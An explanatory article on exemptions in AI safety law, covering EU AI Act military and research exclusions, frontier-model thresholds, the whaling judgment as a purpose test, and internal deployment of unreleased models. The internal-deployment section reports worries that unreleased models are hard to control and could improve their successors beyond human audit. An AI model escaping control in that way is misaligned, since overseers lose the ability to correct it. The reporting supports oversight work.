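# Exemptions for research, health, open-source and low-risk uses in AI safety law

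## What AI safety laws regulate and what an exemption removes

AI safety laws place duties on the companies that develop artificial intelligence, and on the organisations that use it, to prevent harm. Depending on the law, that harm may be an unfair hiring decision, a fault in a surgical robot or a catastrophe involving a very capable model. Almost all of these laws contain exemptions, which are provisions that free an activity, a product or a company from some or all of the law's duties. Lawyers and journalists often call them "carve-outs". Legislators have written exemptions for scientific research, open-source software, medical products, small firms, low-risk tasks and national defence. Mostly they wanted to keep benefits that the duties might prevent, though in some fields they judged that other laws already gave enough protection.

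### Models and uses

A legislature can attach duties to a model or to a use. A model is the trained core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. Some laws regulate models based on their capability, or on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of capability. The developer then owes the duties regardless of what its customers do with the model. Other laws regulate uses based on the sector or purpose, so a program that ranks job applicants may fall under strict rules while one that sorts holiday photographs falls under none, even if both use the same model.

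The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for AI systems, meaning finished products that people can use. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. A system is high-risk if it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan. High-risk systems face the heaviest requirements, including risk management, data quality checks, technical documentation and human oversight. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the Act requires only transparency towards the people who interact with them, and it requires almost nothing for the rest.

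A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which are labelled as having "systemic risk", must also test for and reduce large-scale dangers.

Under the Act, a provider develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally. Most duties begin when a model or system is placed on the market, which means a provider makes it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count free supply and online access as well as sales. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider states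 in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. Several exemptions depend on intended purpose, so a company's own description of its product can help determine whether it is exempt.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed the largest group of duties, the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The current dates, listed below, come from the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* and the amended text.

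| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Scope and definitions; the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
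| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to run at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed sensitive purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

A provider that lawfully put the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

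California and New York regulate by model and company size. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk describes two tiers, with the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) covers the dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In that dispute,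 a "carve-out" is instead a kind of state law that would survive preemption.

### The legal forms of an exemption

The most complete form of exemption is an exclusion from scope. Article 2 of the AI Act removes all obligations under the Act for private individuals who use AI for purely personal ends, for scientific research and, with conditions, for open-source systems. Data protection law, criminal law and product safety law still apply to all of them.

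Legislators can also exclude a field from a law when they expect another law to impose equivalent duties. The Digital Omnibus did this for machinery. Only a few of the AI Act's articles now cover AI in machines, and the Commission must add matching safety requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

A definition can have much the same effect as an exemption without being called one. An AI component of a regulated product is high-risk only if it counts as a "safety component", and the Digital Omnibus narrowed that term to exclude components that serve solely for user assistance, convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety. Software that reduces a lift's electricity use would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, although a second clause brings it back under them if its failure could endanger passengers.

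Thresholds exempt developers below a certain amount of training compute or revenue from some or all of a law's obligations. The California and New York laws use thresholds of this kind. A threshold is easier to check than a purpose, but it ignores everything about the model that the number does not reflect.

A company with lighter duties is still covered by the law but has less to do to comply. Under the amended AI Act, small and medium-sized firms may submit technical documentation on a simplified form, and the bodies that assess their products must accept that form. The safety requirements stay the same.

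Finally, some exemptions apply only after an official grants them. A company applies for a waiver of a particular rule or for a place in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator supervises product testing and sometimes relaxes the rules. In EU sandboxes, the company and the authority agree on a plan for the tests. The Digital Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller firms.

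The form of an exemption affects how much a regulator finds out. An application for a waiver gives the regulator a record, but a company that considers itself outside the scope of the law normally files nothing, so the regulator may learn of its product only after something has gone wrong.

### Four questions about any exemption

Exemptions differ in what triggers them, who decides that they apply, which duties remain, and what ends them. The trigger may be a purpose, a type of product, a licence or a numerical threshold. A regulator may decide whether the exemption applies, or the company that benefits may decide for itself. The remaining duties range from none to nearly the full set. The ending is the easiest part to overlook, but the law needs to specify an event that restores the duties, because AI products change after release. Customers put them to new uses, and developers retrain them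 or sell them in other markets, so an exemption that was appropriate at release may not be a year later.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes military, defence and national-security AI, and the Digital Omnibus left this exclusion unchanged. In Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, legislators explained that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties, and that they considered public international law the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

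An AI system qualifies for the exclusion only if its provider supplies it, or an organisation uses it, "exclusively" for defence, military or national-security ends. The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than the type of organisation, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can benefit. A police force normally cannot, because law enforcement is a separate purpose that the Act regulates. The European Commission also considers Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, subject to the Act. It follows the EU's Court of Justice in interpreting "national security" as protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", for example against terrorism. This does not include road safety or the administration of justice.

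The organisation that makes or uses an AI system decides in the first instance whether the national security exclusion in Article 2(3) applies. The article sets up no application, register or certificate. A regulator or a court may later disagree, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contravenes the court's earlier case law and that national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security in practice. In one such case, *Privacy International* (2020), the court applied EU privacy law to telecommunications companies that a state had ordered to pass data to its security agencies. By contrast, the AI Act's exclusion covers private companies too. That conflict may not be enough to strike the exclusion down, since a legislature can choose to regulate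 less than the treaties permit, but it does give a court reason to read the exclusion narrowly.

An AI system that fits the military exclusion has no remaining duties under the AI Act, but other rules still apply, including international humanitarian law. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who says defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". The exclusion names only AI systems, whereas the Act's research exclusions name both systems and models. A company that sells a general-purpose model across the EU therefore keeps its duties for that model even if an army is among the customers. The position is less clear for a model supplied only to a defence ministry, because a separate sentence in Article 2(3), which preserves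 the member states' powers over national security, might cover it.

The military and national-security exemption ends when a system is used for another purpose, even temporarily. If a border agency borrows an army's recognition software, the agency must make sure the software complies with the Act, and the European Commission expects it to do so before the new use begins. A system intended for both exempt and other purposes from the start never qualifies. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers remote facial recognition both to police forces and for national security, which must meet the Act's requirements as provider. Its national-security customers may still use the product for their own purposes outside the Act, as may an army that buys and adapts an ordinary civilian product.

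The rule is strict on paper, but its critics doubt that anyone can apply it properly when a system moves into civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that a check at that stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX said that a system may be unable to meet civilian standards at all if its developers trained it on classified data or on data from people who never consented. The burden of compliance also falls on the new user, who may know less about the system than anyone else involved.

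It is hard to say how often this happens. Besliu names companies whose technology could serve both military and civilian purposes. The Spanish firm Indra markets one AI product for defence operations and for civil infrastructure. The German firm Hensoldt makes mission computers that can link military sensors to civilian aircraft, though it says that neither the computers nor its sensors have gone into civilian use. These examples show an opportunity for evasion and a reason to want better records, but they are weaker evidence of a pattern of evasion.

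The new timetable temporarily weakens the rule. A police force that took over a military system in December 2026 would face the Act's bans at once, but the high-risk requirements do not start until December 2027. If the force had the system in service before then and nobody redesigned it, the force could have until August 2030 to comply.

Other jurisdictions also exempt defence and national security. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights does not cover national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI used solely for defence or national security, and a presidential decree specifies which AI qualifies. The government therefore decides what is exempt, whereas in the EU whoever makes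 or uses the system decides, at least at first.

### Where general-purpose models do not fit

Apart from thresholds, most exemptions sort AI by purpose, sector or form of release. That suits a product with one use, such as medical software that only reads chest X-rays. A general-purpose model, however, might summarise clinical trials for a hospital, write code for a bank and answer a chemistry student's questions, all with the same parameters. Its provider can state a narrower purpose in the documentation, but this does not remove any of the model's abilities.

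Legislators who want to exempt such a model for one good use could exempt the model itself, but that would free it from the same duties in every other use. They could instead require that the model be used exclusively for the exempt purpose, as the EU did for defence, but then the hospital or laboratory would lose the exemption as soon as the model served anyone else. Exempting only the use avoids both problems in principle. However, someone must then monitor what people do with the model, and if companies apply the exemption to themselves, there may be no one responsible for doing so.

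## Exemptions for scientific research

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Paragraph 6 exempts finished tools that scientists build and use for science, and paragraph 8 exempts work on any AI product, commercial or not, before its release. A laboratory or company decides for itself whether it qualifies for either exclusion and files nothing, as with the national-security exclusion.

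*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) reports that the European Commission did not review the Act's effect on academic research when it proposed the law in 2021, and that early drafts were criticized for having no research exemption. Legislators added both clauses during the negotiations, which may be why the wording suits a manufacturer's laboratory better than a university's.

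### Tools built only for science

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also excludes their output, so predicted protein structures, for example, do not come under the Act merely because an exempt model produced them.

Both the development and the use of a system must qualify for the exemption. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or first uses it itself, for its intended purpose. A laboratory or company that runs its own system in-house has therefore put it into service. Paragraph 6 does not mention placing on the market, the Act's term for a first release to others, and this omission causes most of the difficulty for researchers who publish their models.

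The words "sole purpose" are the strictest part of the clause. The European Union's *Recital 25* cites respect for the freedom of science as a reason for the exclusion, but states that any other AI system remains subject to the Act, even if people may use it for research. A sociologist who sorts interview transcripts with a commercial chatbot is therefore using a regulated product. A general-purpose model that a company offers to many kinds of customer cannot meet the condition, even if some of those customers use it for scientific research.

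The Act does not define "scientific research", and EU law has no common definition. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, point out that the research provisions in the EU's data protection and copyright laws also leave the term undefined. Nothing in paragraph 6 limits the exclusion to universities, whereas New York's frontier law names them in its exemption. Meszaros and colleagues argue that the exclusion depends on whether the activity serves science exclusively, and that an organisation's public or private status is only an indication. Wernick and Meding report that some commentators would extend the exclusion to units such as Google Health under certain circumstances.

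Read literally, paragraph 6 exempts the systems it covers from the whole Act, including the bans. Wernick and Meding doubt that courts would go that far, because legislators prioritised protecting health, safety and fundamental rights when they drew up the list of banned practices. They think researchers could do little more than examine systems built for those practices. On their reading, a laboratory that obtained a commercial social-scoring system and ran it to study its faults could be liable as a deployer, because someone else had developed the system for another purpose.

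### Work before release

Paragraph 8 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion applies whatever the activity's purpose. Recital 25 mentions product-oriented research, so a company that plans from the start to sell its product is exempt until it does. The recital also calls for research to follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding.

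The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. Wernick and Meding think it uncertain whether paragraphs 6 and 8 still apply to general-purpose models or whether this separate wording replaces them. The uncertainty makes little difference to laboratory work, because the exclusions in the definition and in paragraph 8 both end when a model is released.

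The exemption in paragraph 8 also stops applying when testing moves into real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. It does not define "real-world conditions", as Meszaros and colleagues note, so researchers have to infer the boundary from the rules on how to run a test. For a high-risk system, those rules include a testing plan, approval by the authorities, participants' informed consent and a time limit. Researchers can instead test such a system inside a regulatory sandbox.

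The European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left paragraphs 6 and 8 unchanged but gave more developers a lawful way to test outside the laboratory. Previously, the rules for real-world tests outside sandboxes covered only high-risk systems for the listed sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or exam scoring. They now also cover AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. For another group of products, including machinery and aircraft, each member state may permit such tests under a national framework after notifying the Commission. Companies that can legally run field trials have less reason to present them as laboratory work.

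### Disguised products and stranded researchers

Critics worried about such disguises before the Act was final. Liane Colonna, a law scholar at Stockholm University, asked in the title of a 2023 paper whether the exemption was "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage", meaning choosing the label that brings the fewest duties. In the abstract, printed in Aalborg University's seminar announcement *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Colonna argues that the draft failed to acknowledge how research now works, with several disciplines and both public and private bodies in one project.

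Meszaros and colleagues examined the final text with a series of hypothetical cases, mostly medical. Four of them apply paragraph 6 to particular systems.

| Case | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university develops a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only for laboratory research | Yes | Development and use both serve research alone |
| A hospital's research unit develops a lung cancer system and introduces it into routine care | No | Diagnosing patients goes beyond research |
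| A university buys a company's lung cancer system and uses it only for research | No | The company did not develop it solely for research |
| Developers begin a melanoma detector for patients, change their minds, and finish and use it only for research | Unclear | "Sole purpose" may or may not apply to the whole development process |

They also set out the four possible combinations in the abstract. A system is exempt if it meets both conditions, but not if it fails both or if it was built for research and then put to another use. They consider it unclear whether a system built for something else but put into service only for research is exempt, because the wording rules out an exemption but that result would be illogical.

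The purchased lung cancer system and the melanoma detector both belong to this last combination, but only the purchased system's status is clear, because recital 25 keeps other tools under the Act even when researchers use them. The difference is defensible because the company that sold the lung cancer system has the provider's duties anyway, so refusing the exemption adds little burden for the university. The melanoma developers, however, would have to meet requirements written for patient care even though their system will never be used to treat a patient. A court would avoid that outcome if it considered the system's purpose at completion rather than the developers' first idea.

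Another four cases concern attempts to stretch paragraph 8:

- A Belgian company collects data, trains a model and hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India.
- Developers claim to test in a simulation but regularly feed it small amounts of live data.
- A company splits a diagnostic platform into three systems. It declares the one that prepares images for real-world testing and keeps the two that make diagnoses officially in the laboratory, where they can still benefit from the live test.
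- A device in a hospital room silently records doctors and patients and streams the data to a laboratory, where the developer tests its predictions. Nobody at the hospital sees any output.

Meszaros and colleagues consider such methods unlikely to succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU wherever the provider or server is. This reasoning holds for the simulation, the split platform and the silent recorder, assuming the patients are in the EU. It is less convincing for the Indian trial, because its patients are outside the EU. The Act would apply once the company brought the product to the EU, but the trial would be over by then.

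Whether the research exemption covers the silent recorder depends on what the developer is testing. If the system is meant for diagnosis, running it on real consultations may count as testing it for its intended purpose, even with the screen switched off. If the developer is only checking the hardware, the data connection or how well the system handles background noise, the work may still be laboratory development. An inspector would therefore need to know what happens to the recordings after they leave the hospital.

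These cases are all hypothetical. They show that the wording leaves room for evasion, but Meszaros and colleagues collected no data on how often companies exploit it. They give equal weight to the opposite danger, that the law will burden genuine researchers. Public funders often require scientists to share results with industry, and some will not pay for a project without a private partner, so a strict reading of "sole purpose" could penalise researchers for meeting the terms of their grants. A team that gives a disaster-response model to governments and charities might also be treated as having put a regulated system into use, and might then leave the field to companies that can afford to comply. Meszaros and colleagues recommend criteria for deciding when research becomes real-world use, and transparency requirements for projects with private partners.

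Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, attribute the problem to an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research. They expect the exemptions to have the same result as the research provisions in EU data protection law, which they think gave small institutions paperwork instead of freedom. The comparison with data protection is reasonable, but their diagnosis fits paragraph 6 poorly because the exemption there depends on purpose, not profit. Commercial activity becomes relevant through the definition of the market, which matters when researchers publish.

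### Whether publishing a model ends the exemption

Wernick and Meding argue that a scientist can lose the protection of both paragraph 6 and paragraph 8 by uploading a model with a paper. Paragraph 6 covers putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. A release, even a free one, counts as placing on the market only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity". An upload to GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, could meet that condition. If it does, the upload falls outside paragraph 6 and ends the development phase that paragraph 8 protects, possibly for the entire project.

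This would narrow the exemption more for academics than for companies, because major machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS encourage researchers to publish code and models so that others can check the results. A company that keeps its model private can rely on paragraph 8 until it is ready to sell.

The argument depends on the word "commercial". The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its handbook on EU product rules, calls for a case-by-case judgment based on how regularly the supplier provides products, the products' characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists do not count as commercial. A university group that posts one set of model weights with one paper looks much more like a charity than a software company.

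Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" must cover professional activity in general, because the Act lists public authorities among possible providers and regulates many public-sector uses, and those rules would otherwise be pointless. But a public authority can also become a provider by putting its own system into service, and the definition of putting into service has no commercial element. The public-sector rules would therefore still cover many cases even if non-commercial publication did not count as making a system available on the market.

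They also answer an objection based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom of science. They say legislators have already given effect to that freedom through specific exemptions, which do not cover publication. Another objection is that product safety law concerns finished products, not research. They respond that the Act also protects fundamental rights and that an AI system that adapts after release may never be "finished". They agree that some research is too dangerous to publish without controls, but consider duties designed for manufacturers a poor way to identify it.

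Even if publishing a model counts as placing it on the market, most published models would carry few or no duties. The heavy requirements apply to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Because the high-risk rules cover systems rather than models, a researcher who posts only the weights may owe nothing under them, while one who adds an online demonstration has probably released a system. A label that restricts the release to scientific use may also help, because a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose. These precautions work less well for general-purpose models. The duties attach to the model itself, and a research-only restriction would disqualify it from the lighter treatment that the Act gives to open-source releases. Recital 109 suggests that people who develop such models for scientific research owe no provider duties, but it is no more binding than recital 25.

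Wernick and Meding estimate that the Act is more than 50 percent likely to influence research, by analogy with data protection law, whose effects on medical research emerged slowly. They concede that regulators are unlikely to prioritise enforcement against research organisations. The more plausible harm is that university lawyers, faced with possible fines of up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules, will advise against publication even when the law allows it.

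Wernick and Meding noted in 2026 that there was still no case law, but the Commission could remove much of this doubt by issuing guidelines. In its Omnibus proposal of late 2025, it recognised the need for guidelines on both paragraphs, mainly with medical research in mind. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, mentions stakeholders' requests for clarification where it describes the guidance planned for 2026. Wernick and Meding would also like researchers who must comply with the Act to get the concessions it gives small firms.

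### A joint project from training to sale

Suppose a university and a software company train a model that marks school essays. The university wants to study how language models judge writing, and the company hopes to sell a marking tool if the results are good. The Act lists scoring exams as a high-risk purpose.

Training the model and testing it in the laboratory on archived essays fall under paragraph 8, whatever the company hopes to do with the model later. The partners do not yet need paragraph 6, and they could hardly rely on it anyway, because research is not their sole purpose.

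The university then runs the model on ten years of old exam scripts for its study. If it had built the model by itself for that study, paragraph 6 would cover this use. For the joint project, paragraph 8 is the safer basis for exemption. No pupil's mark depends on the result, so the partners can argue that they are still testing a system that is not yet in its intended use.

Next, a school agrees to let the model mark current pupils' essays. This is a test in real-world conditions, so paragraph 8 no longer applies. The partners need an approved plan and the pupils' informed consent, and must stop when the test period ends. Hiding the marks from the teachers would probably not change this, for the same reason as with the silent recorder in the hospital.

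When the partners publish the weights with their paper, paragraph 6 does not exempt them, and the exemption in paragraph 8 no longer applies if the release is a commercial activity. The university would have a good defence if it published alone, but the company's part in the release and its plan to sell a product weaken that defence. If the release counts as commercial, the weights alone may still not trigger high-risk duties, but a website that marks visitors' essays probably would. If the partners had trained a general-purpose model instead, a commercial release would trigger the provider's duties for such models, though an open-source licence would reduce them somewhat.

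Finally, the company sells the marking tool, so neither paragraph applies and the company is now the provider of a high-risk system. If the sale comes before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the grace period for products already on the market applies. The sale does not make the earlier laboratory work unlawful, but the company must document its data and design choices, which will be difficult if it kept poor records during the research. If another company downloads the published weights and builds its own marking tool, it is the provider of that tool.

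The university will presumably want to keep using its own copy for research. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model loses its exemption once it turns out to have commercial value, and find no answer in the Act. The university would struggle to claim that this model was ever solely for research, so it would do best to ask the company to bring the shared system into compliance.

### The whaling judgment as a test of purpose

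No court has yet ruled on what "sole purpose" means in the AI Act, but the International Court of Justice has ruled on a research exemption in whaling law. The 1946 whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". After the convention's members agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005, with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued Japan in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four and ordered it to revoke the permits.

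The International Court of Justice asked first whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether the killing was for the purposes of that research. For the second question, it examined whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The court held that this standard was objective and could not depend simply on the perception of the state that issued the permit, and it expected that state to explain the objective basis for its decision. It did not ask whether the research was important or the best possible.

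The judges also did not define scientific research. Australia proposed four criteria: achievable objectives, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The court considered these more a description of good research than an interpretation of the treaty. It accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as research, so Japan lost only on the question of whether the whaling was for the purpose of research.

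Most of the evidence about the programme's purpose was numerical. Japan caught 853 minke whales in the first season, about 450 in each of several later seasons and 103 in 2012–13, yet it never changed the target or the objectives. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. By the time of the judgment, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives. The court found no sign that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing, and the programme had no end date.

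A similar test for AI would give more weight to how a developer designed and used a system than to what the developer called it. The table adapts the court's factors to AI projects.

| What the court examined | Equivalent question for an AI project |
|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods | Could archived or simulated data answer the research question without exposing people to the system? |
| Choice of sample size | Why does the study need this many users or patients? |
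| Planned and actual catch | Does the system's actual use match the research plan? |
| Time frame | Does the project have interim targets and an end date? |
| Scientific output | Do the results bear on the stated question? |
| Cooperation with related research | Do other researchers in the field work with the project or its data? |

A hospital's research plan might call for 2,000 scans. If its system instead reads every scan for three years, doctors rely on the results and no study is published, the project may still involve research, but the research would not explain why the system was used so widely. That would count heavily against the hospital under the whaling standard, even if its staff believed they were doing science.

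The court accepted mixed motives. Japan could sell the whale meat to fund research, and officials could have other aims, provided that the programme killed no more whales than the research reasonably required. "The research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme", the judges wrote. The word "sole" makes Article 2(6) appear stricter, and a literal reading would disqualify any project with a commercial plan. The court's test suggests a more workable reading, in which a developer may hope for later sales as long as the research alone justifies every aspect of how the system is built and used. Under that reading, the university's essay-marking study might qualify.

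The comparison has limits. EU courts are not bound to follow a judgment on a whaling treaty, and one of the four dissenters, Judge Owada, rejected the majority's method of interpretation. The effects of a diagnostic system are also harder to measure than whale numbers, although scientists writing in *Science* called the approach a model for other complicated disputes, according to *The ICJ Whaling Case*, a critical article on the judgment. The judgment came more than eight years after JARPA II began, and any AI model would be obsolete after that long. A project in its first year, however, has no publications to assess. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, adds that the ruling did not rule out future whaling within the convention's requirements, so a government could try again with a better design.

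The most important difference is in the records. Japan had to issue permits, report them and submit its research plan to an international scientific committee for review, so the court could compare the plan with the catch. An exempt AI project has no permit, and the Act does not require a research plan, so an authority that doubted a claim of "sole purpose" would have to reconstruct the project's aims from whatever the developer had kept. Requiring developers to write and keep a dated research plan would fill much of this gap and add little work.

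## Models used only inside the company that built them

The research exemptions in the EU AI Act fit a laboratory that finishes its work and then releases a product. A company with a very capable model may instead give it to its own staff as soon as training ends and use it for months before release, or never release it. Researchers call this internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it.

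Internal deployment is the hardest case for a research exemption because the most sensitive internal use is research. Staff at AI companies use unreleased models to write training code, run experiments and help design the next model. Nobody outside the company receives a product, so the work resembles the laboratory activity that legislators wanted to protect. But the company often uses its strongest model, sometimes with access to the company's code and computing clusters, and hopes to get a better product. The main worry, as Pistillo describes it, is that AI systems will improve their successors so quickly that people can no longer understand, audit or control the result.

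### How much companies rely on unreleased models

There is no public register of unreleased models, so the evidence comes from employees, journalists and the few outsiders whom companies let in. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen anonymous sources who told the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources described these models as difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some capabilities of unreleased models are publicly known. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased "research" version of Claude, so a law that discouraged all internal use would hinder science.

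The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

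The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

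If the overall rate of progress has doubled, the effect on each researcher must be much larger. Cotra (2026), a METR employee who had no part in the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models. The agreement between the two figures is weaker support than it looks, because people often misjudge their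 own productivity and the model behind the arithmetic is very simple.

Outsiders could easily have missed the lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models could also fit a one-time jump. The internal models' scores are needed to rule that out.

Anthropic's public account was also less informative than its private one. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The confidential version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought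 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

### Four routes into the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not expressly include or exclude internal deployment. In a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo finds four ways to bring internal deployment under Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope.

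| Wording in Article 2(1) | How internal use could qualify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Providers "putting into service" AI systems | The definition includes supply "for own use in the Union" | It applies to systems, not to models alone |
| Providers "placing on the market" AI systems | Use in the developer's own business may count as commercial activity | It stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" |
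| Deployers located in the EU | A deployer is anyone who uses a system under its own authority, including the company that built it | The company needs an office or staff in the EU |
| Output used in the EU | A US company runs the system at home and sends its research results to staff in Europe | Someone in the EU must use the results |

All four depend on a connection with the EU. If a company ran a model entirely in California and gave its European staff no access to the model or its results, the Act would probably not apply until the company released it.

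The own-use wording is the strongest basis because it appears in the Act's definitions, but it would achieve little by itself. The duties for AI systems depend on their risk category, and AI research is not one of the listed high-risk purposes. A company that used an internal system to rank job applicants would have high-risk duties once those rules start, but it would have almost none for a system that only wrote training code. The duties that matter here, such as testing for systemic risk, apply to general-purpose models, and Article 2(1) covers them only when a provider places them on the market.

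Pistillo's answer relies on recital 97, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. A model needs tools, permissions and computing resources before it can do much research, so most internal deployments would involve a system of this kind. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker, specialised internal tools but not its most capable models.

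The best counter-argument comes from the same recital, which exempts a provider from the model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but it may matter a great deal. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, so the two texts are consistent only if some internal processes count and others do not. A company could argue that its research model is not essential because its current products run without it, but a regulator could reply that a model that writes most of the code for the next product is essential to that product.

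The argument from recital 97 is also limited because recitals cannot override the articles of a law. Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption in recital 109 for the same reason. A court may use a recital to clarify an unclear term, but it might find "placing on the market" clear enough already.

### When AI research counts as science

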